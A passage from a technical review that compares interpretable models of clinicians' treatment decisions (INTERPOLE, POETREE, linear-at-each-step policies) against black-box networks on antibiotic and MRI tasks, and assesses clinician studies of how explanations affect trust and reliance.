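These limits apply only to today's measurements. The context encoder can use the history in any way, so the model can partly avoid the limits. If a patient's white cell count was very low yesterday, the encoder can give today's count a negative weight, so that a low count raises the probability of antibiotics. If it was very high yesterday, the weight can be positive. The model then fails mainly on the first day or when a count changes suddenly.

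Deuschel and colleagues simulated a doctor whose rule looks unsuited to a weighted sum. The doctor acts if today's reading is below 0.5, but reverses this rule if the previous reading was 0.5 or higher. The model closely approximated the rule, because a large weight makes the probability change steeply around a single cut-off and the encoder can reverse the weight's sign. The model cannot represent two cut-offs on the same reading, as with the white cell count.

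### INTERPOLE: beliefs about the disease

Hüyük and colleagues built INTERPOLE, which models a doctor as holding beliefs about the patient's condition and acting on them. The designer names the possible conditions in advance. For the MRI task, the conditions are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, and a belief is a probability for each.

After each action a and result z, the model updates the belief b:

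new b(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) × Σₛ b(s) T(s′ | s, a)

T is the chance of moving from condition s to condition s′ between visits, and O is the chance of the result if the patient is in condition s′. The symbol ∝ means the model rescales the answers to add up to 1.

In an invented example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being normal, a 40% chance of being impaired and a 10% chance of having dementia, and conditions don't change between visits. A scan shows a small hippocampus, which the doctor thinks has a 10% chance of appearing in a normal patient, 40% in an impaired patient and 80% in a patient with dementia. Multiplying each belief by the matching chance gives 0.05, 0.16 and 0.08, and rescaling these to add up to 100% gives new beliefs of 17%, 55% and 28%.

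Each action also has a point in the space of beliefs, μₐ, and the model gives the highest probability to the action whose point is nearest:

P(a) ∝ e^(−η × squared distance from b to μₐ)

The number η controls how sharply the probability falls with distance. Suppose η is 5, the point for ordering another scan is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the point for not ordering one is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The probability of ordering another scan then rises from 55% before the result to 96% after it.

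INTERPOLE learns T, O and the points together from the doctors' actions and the patients' results. It doesn't assume that the doctors' beliefs are correct.

With two actions, the squares of the beliefs cancel when one distance is subtracted from the other, which leaves

log-odds of a scan = 2η (μ_scan − μ_no scan) · b + constant

INTERPOLE is also a weighted sum, but of beliefs instead of measurements, and it has the same problem with intermediate cases. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the log-odds of ordering a scan are a weighted average of the log-odds when each of the three conditions is certain. If a doctor would not order a scan once any of the conditions was certain, the model cannot predict a scan while the diagnosis is in doubt, even though doubt is one of the best reasons to order a test.

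Pace and colleagues found that INTERPOLE could not account for doctors who stop ordering scans once they have diagnosed dementia, and they blame the form of the model. But the formula allows any log-odds of ordering a scan for each of the three diagnoses a doctor can be certain of, including a high value for impairment and low values for the other two. The fault may therefore lie in the particular model they fitted.

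INTERPOLE also predicts each action only from the doctor's estimated beliefs about the patient's disease, so two patients with the same estimated beliefs get the same prediction even if their charts differ. This suits dementia, where doctors think in terms of stages. It may suit the antibiotic task less well, because a doctor may continue a drug simply to finish the course. Yesterday's prescription can enter the model through the transition and observation functions, T and O, but it affects today's prediction only if it changes the beliefs.

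### POETREE: a tree that carries a history

POETREE, the model by Pace and colleagues, is a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction. The tree is soft, which means that a patient goes right or left at each split with some probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · [hₜ, xₜ] + b))

Here xₜ is the current observation and hₜ is the history vector, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. Each leaf, or endpoint, of the tree has a fixed probability for each action.

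Suppose a patient has a probability of 0.9 of going right at the first split and 0.8 of going right again at the second. The patient then reaches the last leaf with a probability of 0.72. Suppose that leaf gives antibiotics a probability of 85%, and the other two leaves, which have path probabilities of 0.18 and 0.10, give 50% and 30%. The weighted average is 73%.

Training starts with a small tree and tries splitting each leaf in two. It keeps a split only if predictions improve on patients held back for checking. On the MRI task, the finished trees were about three splits deep.

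A tree can easily represent the two rules that a weighted sum cannot. One split can pick out high white cell counts and another low ones, and a split on the count can follow a split on fever. A tree is worse at rules that add up many small contributions. If doctors treat whenever temperature plus white cell count exceeds some total, a tree that splits on one measurement at a time needs many splits to approximate the diagonal boundary in steps.

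Deuschel and colleagues describe the history as an added constant, which is right for any one split, where it moves the threshold. With a temperature weight of 2, for example, a constant of −2 puts the threshold at 1 standard deviation above average, and a constant of −3 puts it at 1.5. But because the constant is inside the splits, the history can also send patients down different branches. High creatinine could then favour antibiotics in one branch and count against them in another, an effect that a constant added to the final log-odds could not produce.

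The tree's memory is more restrictive. In the version that Pace and colleagues used for most of their work, each leaf has one fixed history vector, and the model passes on the vector from the most likely leaf. The only information it keeps about a patient is which leaf they reached. A tree with eight leaves can pass on only eight different vectors, so it might record that creatinine was high yesterday but not whether it was 1.5 or 2.5 standard deviations above average.

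Pace and colleagues tested POETREE, their decision-tree model, on an artificial task where doctors treat anyone with a positive test in the last three steps. The model needed leaves that combined their own vector with the vector from the previous step. With those leaves, it had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for an LSTM and 0.84 for INTERPOLE.

A more serious omission for the antibiotic task is the doctor's last decision. The tree's inputs are the old history vector and the current measurements, and its outputs include the predicted action and the next history vector. What the doctor actually did is not an input, so if the tree predicts antibiotics and the doctor withholds them, the next day's inputs don't include that decision.

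### Making the tree readable

At each split, the trained tree uses a weighted sum of every measurement and every number in the history vector, so nobody could read it as a flow chart. Pace and colleagues simplify it afterwards. They add the history terms to the constant, keep only the measurement with the largest weight at each split, and remove branches that few patients reach.

On the MRI task, the full tree had an AUROC of 0.62 and the simplified version had 0.59. Comparisons with other models use the 0.62, although the flow charts Pace and colleagues showed to clinicians had one measurement per split. On the antibiotic task, the share of correct predictions fell from 79.9% to 75.9%.

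Training a tree with later simplification in mind can make the simplified tree more accurate. On an artificial task with 15 inputs, a penalty that pushed the weights towards zero lowered the full tree's accuracy by 0.7% but raised the simplified tree's by 5%. When Pace and colleagues started the MRI tree from a published diagnostic guideline instead of random weights, training was 1.4 times faster and one of their accuracy scores rose slightly.

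### The published scores

Deuschel and colleagues compare all these models on the two tasks. Both models that use recurrent networks come in two versions, one with a plain RNN and one with an LSTM.

| Model | Antibiotics: AUROC | Antibiotics: Brier | MRI: AUROC | MRI: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| INTERPOLE, scores from its own paper | – | – | 0.60 | 0.17 |
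| INTERPOLE, as run by Pace and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| POETREE | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Separate regression for each condition | – | – | 0.71 | – |
| Linear at each step (either version) | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| RNN | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

On this evidence, a model that is linear at each step is almost as accurate as a black box and much more accurate than earlier interpretable models. Deuschel and colleagues report a 22% improvement in AUROC over the previous best on the antibiotic task, and conclude that their method closes the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box policies.

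But they copied the INTERPOLE and POETREE scores from the earlier papers instead of running the methods themselves. They said the methods were "task-specific or closed-source", although Pace and colleagues give the address of a public code repository for POETREE. The copied scores are comparable with their own only if the patients, inputs and test procedure match, and there is good reason to think they don't.

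INTERPOLE's developers measured an AUROC of 0.60 on the MRI task, but Pace and colleagues measured 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The developers had 1,737 patients and Pace and colleagues had about 1,625, and that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### Comparing each model with its own network

Each of the three papers also trained a recurrent network as a black-box rival, on the same data as its readable model. These pairs are a better guide to the cost of readability than scores from different papers:

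| Task and paper | Readable model | Recurrent network in the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| MRI, Hüyük and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| MRI, Pace and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| MRI, Deuschel and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.71 (LSTM) |
| Antibiotics, Pace and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Antibiotics, Deuschel and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.84 (LSTM) |

The two models in each paper score within 0.03 of each other, but the network's score on the antibiotic task rises from 0.67 in Pace and colleagues' paper to 0.84 in Deuschel and colleagues' paper. Both networks were LSTMs with 64 numbers in their internal state, so they were almost the same, and they were tested on almost the same patients. The 0.17 difference between their scores is larger than the 0.14 difference between POETREE and the linear-at-each-step model, so the change in set-up could account for much of the apparent gain.

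Deuschel and colleagues repeated the antibiotic comparison with all eight original measurements, including haemoglobin, and the LSTM still scored 0.82, so dropping haemoglobin is not the reason. The linear-at-each-step model scored 0.79 or 0.80, depending on the encoder, and logistic regression scored 0.60. Using the previous day's measurements is also unlikely to be the reason, because older readings should make prediction harder.

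### How yesterday's prescription enters

Access to the previous prescription is a more promising explanation. Deuschel and colleagues state in their appendix that their black-box networks receive the current measurements and the previous action at every step, and that their context encoder also receives all past actions. POETREE does not receive past actions. Pace and colleagues describe recurrent networks in general as receiving them, but don't make clear whether the network they tested did.

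The sizes of the patient groups described earlier allow a rough estimate of how much this one input is worth. In the training data, 1,707 patients received antibiotics throughout, 384 never did, 240 received them only on day 1, and 232 on days 1 and 2. These 2,563 patients account for 5,126 decisions on days 2 and 3:

- Doctors gave antibiotics in 3,646 of the decisions, always to patients who had also received them the day before.
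- Doctors withheld antibiotics in the other 1,480, and in 1,008 of these the patient had also gone without the day before.

A rule that repeats yesterday's decision would be right on 100% of treated days and 68% of untreated days. For a yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC is the average of these two shares, which is 0.84.

Another 375 patients followed other patterns, and including them would put the AUROC anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89, depending on what those patterns were. The estimate also leaves out day 1, when there is no earlier prescription to repeat, and assumes the group descriptions are exact, although Deuschel and colleagues formed the groups from the model's weights. Even so, this rough estimate suggests that a rule using no measurements could come close to the best published scores.

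Deuschel and colleagues do not state which inputs they gave the logistic regression, but one that included yesterday's prescription would almost certainly have scored higher than 0.57. The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 is therefore probably due more to missing information than to the limits of a weighted sum.

The Brier scores support this. In the same group of patients, doctors gave antibiotics in 71% of decisions on days 2 and 3, or 76% if day 1 is included. A model that predicted that same probability for every patient would have a Brier score between 0.18 and 0.21. Logistic regression, INTERPOLE and POETREE all score between 0.19 and 0.21, so by this measure they had learned very little about who gets antibiotics. Always predicting antibiotics would also be right 71% to 76% of the time, about as often as the simplified version of POETREE.

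### The missing comparison

A fair rival to the linear-at-each-step model would be an ordinary logistic regression with yesterday's prescription, aₜ₋₁, and its products with today's measurements:

log-odds = b₀ + b · xₜ + aₜ₋₁ (c₀ + c · xₜ)

With seven measurements, this model has 16 coefficients. The weights are b for patients who went without antibiotics yesterday and b + c for those who received them, so creatinine's weight can have opposite signs in the two groups. The model has no neural network and amounts to two fixed equations that would fit on one page.

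Deuschel and colleagues came close to running this test with the two second-day regressions described earlier. But they used them to interpret the model and did not report the regressions' predictive accuracy.

If the 16-coefficient model scored 0.81, the encoder, which nobody can read, would add almost nothing on this task, and a hospital could do without it. If it scored 0.75, the older history or subtler changes in the weights would matter. The published results are consistent with either.

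### The cost of the linear step

The comparison between the model that is linear at each step and the black boxes is sounder, because Deuschel and colleagues trained all of them on the same data and gave them the same history.

On the antibiotic task, the black-box models scored slightly higher in every comparison. With seven measurements, the RNN beat the linear model with an RNN encoder by 0.01, and the LSTM beat its counterpart by 0.02. With eight measurements, both gaps were 0.02. A gap of 0.02 means about two more correct rankings per 100 pairs of treated and untreated patient-days.

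In the first version of their paper, Deuschel and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.01 across ten resampled datasets for both types of model. An average over ten runs is more precise than a single run, so the gap is probably real, though small. Their claim that the method matches black-box performance is therefore roughly right but slightly too strong for this task.

The cause of the gap is unclear. The black box may have learned that very high and very low white cell counts both matter, or that some readings matter only in combination. The lasso penalty may also have slightly reduced the linear model's accuracy. Adding squares and products of the readings to the weighted sum would help identify the cause. If the gap closed, the missing terms were responsible, and the designer could keep the few that improved accuracy.

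### More information or a more flexible model

The MRI task has only twelve possible observations at the current visit, so a table with one probability for each could represent any rule based on that visit alone. A more flexible model can therefore add little there, and most of the improvement over logistic regression has to come from earlier visits.

The separate regressions account for past results without a neural network, by fitting one regression for each combination of those results at each visit. They scored within 0.01 of the linear-at-each-step model and both black boxes. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was about 0.02 for each network, so this task shows no sign of a trade-off between transparency and accuracy.

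Logistic regression, at 0.66, also beat the published scores of INTERPOLE and POETREE, although both use the patient's history. Pace and colleagues list logistic regression among the methods they implemented, but leave its score out of their main results. The only model without history in their results for the MRI task is a simple tree, at 0.53. POETREE's score looks much less impressive next to logistic regression than next to this tree. A reader who saw only the comparison with the tree would reasonably conclude that history was essential and that POETREE used it well.

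On this task, Deuschel and colleagues improved accuracy more by giving the encoder each patient's age and gender, which raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.763, than by moving from separate regressions to a neural network. They do not report how the black-box models or an ordinary regression would have scored with the same two inputs. Separate regressions cannot handle exact ages, because almost every patient would be in their own group, but a designer could use age bands or add age as an ordinary input.

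### The wider dispute

Reviews of clinical prediction have also found unfair comparisons. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC between the two methods was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning had a higher AUROC on average, by an amount equivalent to an increase from 0.75 to about 0.81.

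That result is evidence against the common assumption that more complex models predict better. Complexity may still help on some tasks, even if the average difference is zero. Many of the studies also predicted an outcome from a modest list of measurements, where a weighted sum gives up the least accuracy. Predicting from several days of a patient's history is harder, because someone has to decide how to include that history in the sum.

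*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives a theoretical argument for Rudin's claim that simple models usually do as well as complex ones on structured data. It considers all the models of some flexible type that predict almost as well as the best one, a collection called the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it is likely to include a simple model.

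As a rough calculation, suppose that 1% of the models in a flexible class are nearly as good as the best, and that the class contains 500 simple models scattered through it as if at random. The chance that none of the 500 is nearly as good is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If only one model in a million were that good, that chance would be 99.95%.

Simple models are not really scattered at random, so the argument gives a reason to look for a good one but no guarantee of finding it. The size of the set is also hard to measure, but Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several different methods perform about equally well on the same data, the set is probably large and a simpler model may well exist.

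The MRI task shows this sign clearly, since the separate regressions and three kinds of network all score 0.71 or 0.72. Scores on the antibiotic task vary more, from 0.57 to 0.84, but the test requires that all the methods receive the same inputs, and some may not have received the earlier prescriptions. Among the models that certainly did, the AUROCs range only from 0.82 to 0.84, apart from the copied score for INTERPOLE.

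The drawback of a large Rashomon set is that equally accurate models can explain the same behaviour differently. Hüyük and colleagues simulated doctors who overestimated how reliably a test detects a disease and declared a patient healthy once they were about 90% confident. INTERPOLE recovered that threshold, but a rival method that first learned how the disease and the test really worked estimated it at about 70%. Both methods correctly reproduced the doctors' tendency to stop after two negative tests. A simple, readable model with a good score may therefore still describe the doctors' reasoning wrongly.

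### Large health-record models

The health-record transformers described earlier use far more information, and they generally matched or beat purpose-built models. To measure how much accuracy a readable model gives up on such tasks, researchers would need to compare the transformers with a simple model that receives the same records. One candidate is a logistic regression on summaries of the record, such as how often a patient has had each diagnosis and how long ago the last one was. It would use most of the record but lose the detailed order of events, so if a transformer did better, the difference would measure how much that order matters. A regression given only today's blood results would do worse for the same reason as the one on the antibiotic task, and researchers would learn little from the size of that gap about how accurate weighted sums can be.

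### When a trade-off appears

There is a true trade-off between transparency and accuracy when a black box still predicts better after the readable model has been given the same information and the obvious extra terms have been tried. This is most likely when individual inputs have no meaning on their own. A cardiologist can learn almost nothing from a single voltage reading in an electrocardiogram, because the information is in the shape of the wave. No fixed set of weights on the individual readings can account for a wave that starts a little earlier or later. The electrocardiogram network described earlier came close to a black box's accuracy only by setting 60,000 weights for each recording, which is too many for a clinician to read.

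Transparency can also reduce accuracy at the last step, when designers simplify a model so that people can read it. On the MRI task in the POETREE paper, the full tree was slightly more accurate than the LSTM (0.62 against 0.59), but the simplified tree only matched the LSTM. Readers can't see this loss if a paper reports the full model's accuracy but displays the simplified model.

The difference in accuracy also depends on the amount of data. A flexible model needs many examples to learn an unusual combination of readings, and with few patients it may learn chance patterns instead. The antibiotic models were trained on about 2,900 patients, which may be too few for a black box to find everything it could. With a hundred times as many, the gap of 0.02 could widen, but a designer could also use the extra data to choose which squares and products to include in the equation.

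## How practitioners rate different forms of explanation

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy from records alone, but they have to ask clinicians whether the model is readable. INTERPOLE and POETREE both did this for their models of the MRI decision.

### Triangles, tables and flow charts

Hüyük and colleagues surveyed nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. Each clinician saw a short presentation on the data and the terms, then answered two multiple-choice questions. Each question stated a hypothesis and asked which of several displays expressed it most readily. The clinicians did not know which method the researchers had developed.

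The first question was about how to show one patient's history. All nine clinicians chose the path of the doctor's beliefs, as estimated by INTERPOLE, over the latest decision and result or the full list of decisions and results. The path is drawn inside a triangle whose corners stand for normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. A dot near a corner means that the doctor is almost certain of that condition, and a dot in the middle means that all three seem equally likely.

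The second question compared two ways to show a policy. One divided the triangle into regions where the doctor would or would not order a scan. The other was a reward function, which lists how much the doctor is supposed to value each action in each condition. Seven of the nine preferred the regions, but this result is weaker than it looks, because seven or more would have chosen the regions about 9% of the time if they had all picked at random.

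The clinicians' comments are more informative than their votes. One said they always prefer pictures to tables, and another thought any diagram was better than none, so the triangle may have won partly because it was a picture. The survey did not include a simple graph of the dementia rating over time. A third could not interpret the scale on the triangle's sides and said that doctors are more familiar with the full list, which looks like an electronic record. A fourth found the triangle the clearest illustration but said it "conveys the least actual data".

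The most serious objection came from a clinician who liked the triangle but rejected the hypothesis it showed, that an MRI scan had made the patient's impairment apparent. The clinician said that a worsening dementia rating had already done so, and that doctors order these scans to rule out other causes, such as ones that need surgery. The clinician still considered the triangle the best expression of the "(false) hypothesis". Practitioners rated only how well a display conveyed a claim, so a display could be rated best even if its claim was false.

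This objection also affects INTERPOLE's estimate that 6.5% of patients were scanned late. The method flags a patient when decline becomes nearly certain right after a late scan. If the dementia rating caused that jump in certainty, an earlier scan might not have led to an earlier diagnosis.

Pace and colleagues followed the same procedure with five UK clinicians of different seniority, who scored several policies out of ten for how well they could understand the decision process. This time the options included a flow chart as well as the triangle, and all five clinicians preferred the flow chart. They said it was closest to how they work, ruling out diagnoses, treatments or tests one after another.

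Clinicians in both surveys objected to the triangle's shape. Cognitive decline is a continuum, and the three corners are points along it. The triangle also joins normal functioning directly to dementia, as if patients could skip the stage in between. Some clinicians could not see how a test result moved the dot. A weighted sum of today's measurements avoids that last problem, because each term starts from a value on the patient's chart.

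### The most understandable policy predicted almost nothing

The POETREE survey also included a tree that ignores the patient's history, and it got the highest score:

| Policy | What the clinicians saw | Score out of 10 | AUROC, MRI | AUROC, antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | One fixed flow chart | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| POETREE | A flow chart that changes with the history | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
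| INTERPOLE | Regions in a triangle of beliefs | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Recurrent network | Eight unlabelled numbers per visit | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The winning tree ranked patients barely better than guessing on the MRI task and no better than guessing on the antibiotic task. It predicted 75% of the MRI decisions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.53, so most of that accuracy must have come from one decision being much more common than the other. A chart that always recommended a scan would be even easier to understand, so being easy to understand doesn't show that a model predicts well.

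The clinicians had good reason to score it so highly, because they were asked whether they could follow the rule on the chart, and they could. But an explanation of an imitation model is useful only if the rule also describes what doctors do, and nobody can tell that from the chart. Pace and colleagues describe a presentation that covered the dataset and the types of policy, but they don't mention giving the clinicians any accuracy figures.

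The clinicians liked how POETREE used one visit's result to produce a new tree for the next visit, but they rated it one point lower than the simpler tree because they found its history vector hard to interpret. They would probably have the same complaint about a model that is linear at each step, since its context encoder also stores the history in unlabelled numbers.

The network's score of 0.3 doesn't show how clinicians would rate a black box with a post hoc explanation, because the survey illustrated the network with the raw numbers of its internal state. No hospital would show those to a doctor, and a developer would be more likely to add a SHAP chart. Pace and colleagues ran a SHAP analysis of their network but didn't use it in the survey.

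All four averages end in .3, but the average of five whole-number scores can only end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. Some clinicians may have given fractions of a point, or perhaps only three gave scores. One of the five had also helped the researchers turn a published guideline into a starting tree for POETREE, and so was not a complete outsider.

### Rules that anyone can follow

A policy can be readable and accurate and still puzzle a doctor. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022) used data on 1,056 HIV patients from a randomized trial to develop a policy that recommends treatments instead of imitating doctors. For each patient, it recommends either zidovudine alone or zidovudine combined with zalcitabine.

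The policy has five rules, each giving a range for each of several measurements. A patient who is inside every range of at least one rule gets both drugs, and everyone else gets zidovudine alone. With two measurements, the ranges would form a rectangle on a graph, and with three, a box. A hyperbox extends this to more than three measurements.

One rule covers patients who meet all of these conditions:

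- age from 23 to 40
- body weight from 52.39 to 83 kg
- CD4 count from 450 to 630
- CD8 count (another type of immune cell) from 370 to 978
- Karnofsky score, a rating of how well a patient manages daily life, from 90 to 100

Anyone can apply these rules, but the recommendations may make little medical sense. For a 35-year-old who weighs 70 kg and has a CD8 count of 900 and a Karnofsky score of 90, the policy recommends both drugs at a CD4 count of 400, zidovudine alone at 430, and both drugs again at 500. This pattern has no obvious medical reason and may only reflect which patients happened to be in the trial.

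Eight doctors and two pharmacists in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland replied to the researchers' emailed questionnaire. They rated three formats from 0 ("black box") to 10 ("fully transparent"). The survey was not blind, since the researchers introduced the rules as their own new system and told participants that the other two formats had no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. Even so, the rules scored no higher than the others overall, and participants slightly preferred decision trees.

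Nine of the ten practitioners rated the rules above 5, the neutral score, and nine would consider using the recommendations. The one who would not, a Swiss doctor, had given the rules a 9, while the one who had rated the rules 5 or lower would consider using the recommendations. Two people are not much evidence, but like the result for the tree without history, their answers suggest that finding a policy readable is different from finding it worth using.

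### Ratings of a weighted sum

The other format in the questionnaire was a linear score. Of the formats in these policy surveys, it was the closest to a model that is linear at each step. The score has a fixed coefficient for each of the patient's characteristics, and the practitioner gives both drugs if the weighted sum is zero or more. The coefficient is 0.0262 for age and 0.0075 for body weight, so a 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg gets 1.05 points for age and 0.53 for weight.

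Opinions of this score varied widely; one German doctor gave it a 3 and one Swiss doctor gave it a 9. The researchers had told participants that they would have to do the calculation by hand, which may have put some of them off. Hospital software would do the sum and could display each contribution. The coefficients were the same for every patient, so the ratings don't show how clinicians would react to an equation that changes overnight.

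There is better evidence on displays of contributions. In July 2026, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, reported a study of 39 nurses and doctors at two US academic health systems. The model was an LSTM that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, the participants saw three post hoc explanations in random order:

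- An attribution showed graphs of the measurements over time, with bars for how much each reading had affected the predicted risk.
- A counterfactual showed what would have to be different for the patient to leave the riskiest 5%, such as a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure.
- A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group, such as a heart rate above 92 and a breathing rate above 20, almost regardless of the other readings.

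After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with three statements from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral and 1 means "agree somewhat". They could also revise their list of the five measurements that best indicated the patient's risk. The averages were:

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
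| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of five | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions came first on every measure, and 15 of the 24 written comments about them were positive, compared with 4 of 23 for counterfactuals and 5 of 25 for rules. But their lead in the ratings was only about 0.2 points, on a scale where one point separates "neutral" from "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

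The researchers' display also gave the attributions an advantage. The task was to list five important measurements, and the attributions showed the five highest-scoring ones plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. The counterfactuals showed fewer than four on average, as did the rules.

Most participants wanted short explanations. Of 39 participants, 30 preferred attributions that showed only the top few measurements, and 32 of 38 preferred rules that showed only the main conditions. Eighteen wanted to see more than one type of explanation together. Doctors rated explanations as more important after using them (1.89, up from 1.50), while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is less likely to change.

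These results are moderately encouraging for a model that is linear at each step. Its contributions would look much like an attribution, and the antibiotic model has only seven measurements to display. But the attributions in this study covered readings from earlier in the stay as well as the latest ones, while the linear model's sum covers only the current step. Clinicians might like it less once they noticed that the earlier readings were missing.

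### Trust in predictions that were never wrong

Higher trust is an improvement only if the predictions are trustworthy. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the model rated all five patients as high-risk, and a clinician on the research team had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so participants had good reason to trust every prediction. The same explanations might have increased their trust in a false alarm just as much.

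Research on medical imaging has the same gap. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 33 studies measured trust directly, and 24 of them found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, and two found mixed results or no effect.

People can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists were tested on six types of output and often understood less than they thought. Asking people only whether they understood would miss this problem. In another study, with 28 clinicians, adding detail made the explanations harder to understand and left trust unchanged.

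About two-thirds of the imaging studies (33 of 51) had ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, a rating they gave automatically to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. By that standard, the INTERPOLE and POETREE surveys would be high-risk, and the survey on hyperbox rules would be moderate-risk at best.

Preferences may also depend on the type of data. In the largest imaging study, 118 participants preferred counterfactuals to heat maps from LIME and a similar method, whereas the nurses and doctors in the deterioration study liked counterfactuals least. This may be because people can see the difference in an altered image at a glance, while several altered graphs take time to compare. But the participants in the imaging study were not experts, which could instead explain the difference between the two results.

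### What to ask about a model whose weights change

Deuschel and colleagues report no clinician study in the main text of their paper. They argue that the model's form makes it readable because its equations, unlike a POETREE tree, need no simplification. But clinicians could read the equations correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions from them.

A useful survey would therefore ask questions that have right and wrong answers. The treated patient from the earlier example would do, with a creatinine reading of +2, a creatinine weight of −0.9 and a 65% probability of antibiotics:

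1. What would happen to the probability if today's creatinine were average? It would rise to 92%, which a clinician should be able to work out at least roughly from the display.
2. What would the probability be if the patient had not received antibiotics yesterday? The equation doesn't show this, so the right answer is "I can't tell".
3. Does the negative weight mean that antibiotics would harm this patient? No, because the model only learned what doctors tend to do.
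4. Creatinine slightly favoured antibiotics before treatment began. Why does it now count against them? The model set new weights after the first dose.

The second question may be the most revealing, because a clinician who confidently gives a number has mistaken an explanation of today's measurements for an explanation of the whole decision. The fourth would test whether seeing the weights helps if the equation keeps changing, which the senior clinician in Toronto doubted.

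The survey would also need better comparisons than a list of unlabelled numbers. One group could see an ordinary logistic regression that includes yesterday's prescription, and another could see an LSTM with a SHAP chart. All participants should know how accurate each model is, or they could again rate a simple but useless model highest. Some participants should see weights from a different patient. If they rated these as highly as the real ones, the ratings would reflect the display's appearance more than its content.

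Someone other than the model's developers should choose the cases, including some that the model gets wrong. The survey would also have to be much larger. If 60% of clinicians answered a question correctly with one display and 80% with another, researchers would need roughly 80 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

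## Whether explanations improve treatment decisions

A clinician can like an explanation, and even understand it, without making better decisions. Appropriate reliance is what matters for patients, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation keeps a clinician from accepting bad advice only if the reasons behind that advice look bad, and from ignoring good advice only if the reasons behind it are persuasive.

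### Why agreement is a poor measure

Many studies count how often clinicians do what the system recommends. An invented example shows what this count misses. Suppose a system advises for or against antibiotics for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Three doctors use it differently:

| Doctor | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
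| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Follows selectively | 75 | 5 | 80% | 90 |
| Follows four times in five, at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |

The last two doctors agree with the system equally often, but the selective one makes 22 more correct decisions. If an explanation led the selective doctor to follow every recommendation, agreement would rise to 100% and ten more patients would get the wrong treatment.

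Agreement also includes cases where the doctor would have done the same thing anyway. To separate these, researchers can ask for a decision before and after the advice and calculate the weight of advice:

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the system recommends 200 and the doctor settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5. This measures how much the recommendation influenced the doctor, but the value would be the same if 200 ml an hour were dangerous.

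Treatment policies often have no agreed right answer to be scored against. Doctors who treat sepsis choose very different doses for the same patient, and nobody knows which is best. This makes it much easier to show that advice changed a dose than that the change was an improvement.

### Sepsis doses with and without reasons

The AI Clinician is the subject of the most extensive series of experiments on a learned clinical policy. Its developers used reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

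In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, they saw only the clinical data. In the others, they also saw the doses that other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a chart of the inputs that had mattered most.

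Recommendations without an explanation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose using the data alone, and recommendations with an explanation changed it by 85 ml an hour. Both changed the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors spent about as long on each case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so they cannot have studied it for long.

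These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show that doses moved towards the AI's recommendation or improved. Doctors' doses became more varied when the AI recommended a higher dose than they would otherwise have given, and less varied when it recommended a lower one. A hospital that bought such a tool to standardise care could therefore end up with more varied doses.

Doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it 1.97. These ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. This is a problem for the preference surveys described earlier, because a clinician who calls an explanation useful may not be using it.

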